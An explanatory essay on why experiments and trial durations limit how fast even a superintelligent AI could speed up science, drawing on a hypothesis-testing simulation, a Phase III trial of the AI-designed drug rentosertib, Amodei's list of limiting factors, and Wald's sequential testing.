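The chokepoints were ten hypotheses on which many others depended. Testing each one took 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one, a delay similar to waiting for official approval. These delays hardly affected an agent that already wasted most of its time, but they made the superintelligent agent about five times slower in the digital setting.

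Much of this follows from how Luuk set up the model. The agent he calls "regular" picks the best hypothesis 10% of the time, and no agent can exceed 100%, so none can be more than ten times as intelligent. There is little room above human scientists if they deliberately pick the best hypothesis half the time, but a lot if they do so one time in a million, and we can't learn from the simulation which is closer to the truth. The model's list of hypotheses is also short, whereas Luuk himself cites an estimate of 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, and someone who tested those at random would almost never find a useful one.

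Luuk also assumes that each test concerns one hypothesis and reveals nothing about the others. Suppose one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A chemist could instead mix half the samples together and test the mixture to learn which half contains the contaminated one. Halving that group again and again in the same way would find the sample in only 10 tests. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, but in this example the factor grows with the number of samples, from 50 for 1,000 samples to 25,000 for a million.

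Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption. He accepts that a better instrument could make later tests much faster, although scientists would first have to test the instrument. Every agent in the simulation also eventually makes roughly the same discoveries, so the model measures how fast a mind reaches a given result and leaves out results that a weaker mind would never reach.

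Regardless of these assumptions, if a goal requires a certain number of tests, one after another, no mind can reach it in less time than those tests take. In the physical setting, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, about as long as nine tests take.

### A trial that takes a year

Drug trials have a minimum of this kind. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, the company announced that the first patient had received the drug in what it calls the world's first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

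According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the phase III trial of Rentosertib will recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Patients are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which they get. The trial mainly measures how much air patients can forcefully breathe out and how quickly that amount falls over 52 weeks.

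An AI that designed a better molecule in an afternoon would still have to wait a year to see the effects of a year of treatment. The whole trial would take longer than a year, because patients join at different times and the last to join must also be followed for a year. A better planner could recruit patients faster by using more hospitals, or choose a measurement that varies less by chance. Halving the measurement's standard deviation would cut the number of patients needed by three quarters.

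It might also find an early sign in the blood that predicts the condition of the lungs a year later. Researchers would first have to show that the sign is reliable. That normally takes a long study, but records from earlier trials might already contain the evidence.

### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before he led Anthropic, suggests asking how much a task would benefit from extra intelligence, just as an air force might ask whether it is short of pilots or planes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI:

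- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
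- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow many projects down.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects extra intelligence to find ways round many of these limits over time, such as replacing experiments on animals with experiments on cells. He estimates that major discoveries in biology, usually new tools or techniques, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers, because the same few people tend to make them and many of the discoveries don't depend on one another.

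His best example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists took about 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. A better mind might have seen the possibility sooner, but some of the delay came from missing experiments, since researchers did not confirm until 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses. The tenfold figure is a guess by someone who runs an AI company, though his reasons are specific enough for historians of biology to check.

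### Fewer experiments, or more at once

Statisticians can sometimes calculate exactly how much an experiment can be improved. The trial with 1,080 patients fixes that number in advance. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a method that checks the evidence after every patient and stops as soon as it is strong enough. With the same risk of error, it needs only about 530 patients on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other method needs fewer on average, so even a superintelligence couldn't do better without measuring something more informative than whether each patient recovered.

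Wald's method reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but it doesn't always save time. If each result took a year to appear and doctors waited for it before treating the next patient, the trial would last for centuries. Real trials often check the results a few times along the way instead of after every patient.

Running experiments in parallel can save time even when nobody chooses them well. Suppose a cure requires five discoveries, each of which depends on the last, and every test takes a year. Scientists who find the right hypothesis on the fourth try each time need 20 years. If they test four hypotheses at once at each step, they need only five years, the same as a mind that always guesses right.

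Neither approach can take less than five years. To finish sooner, a mind would have to find a quicker test or work out some of the discoveries from existing data. If it found two of the five in existing data, it would need three years.
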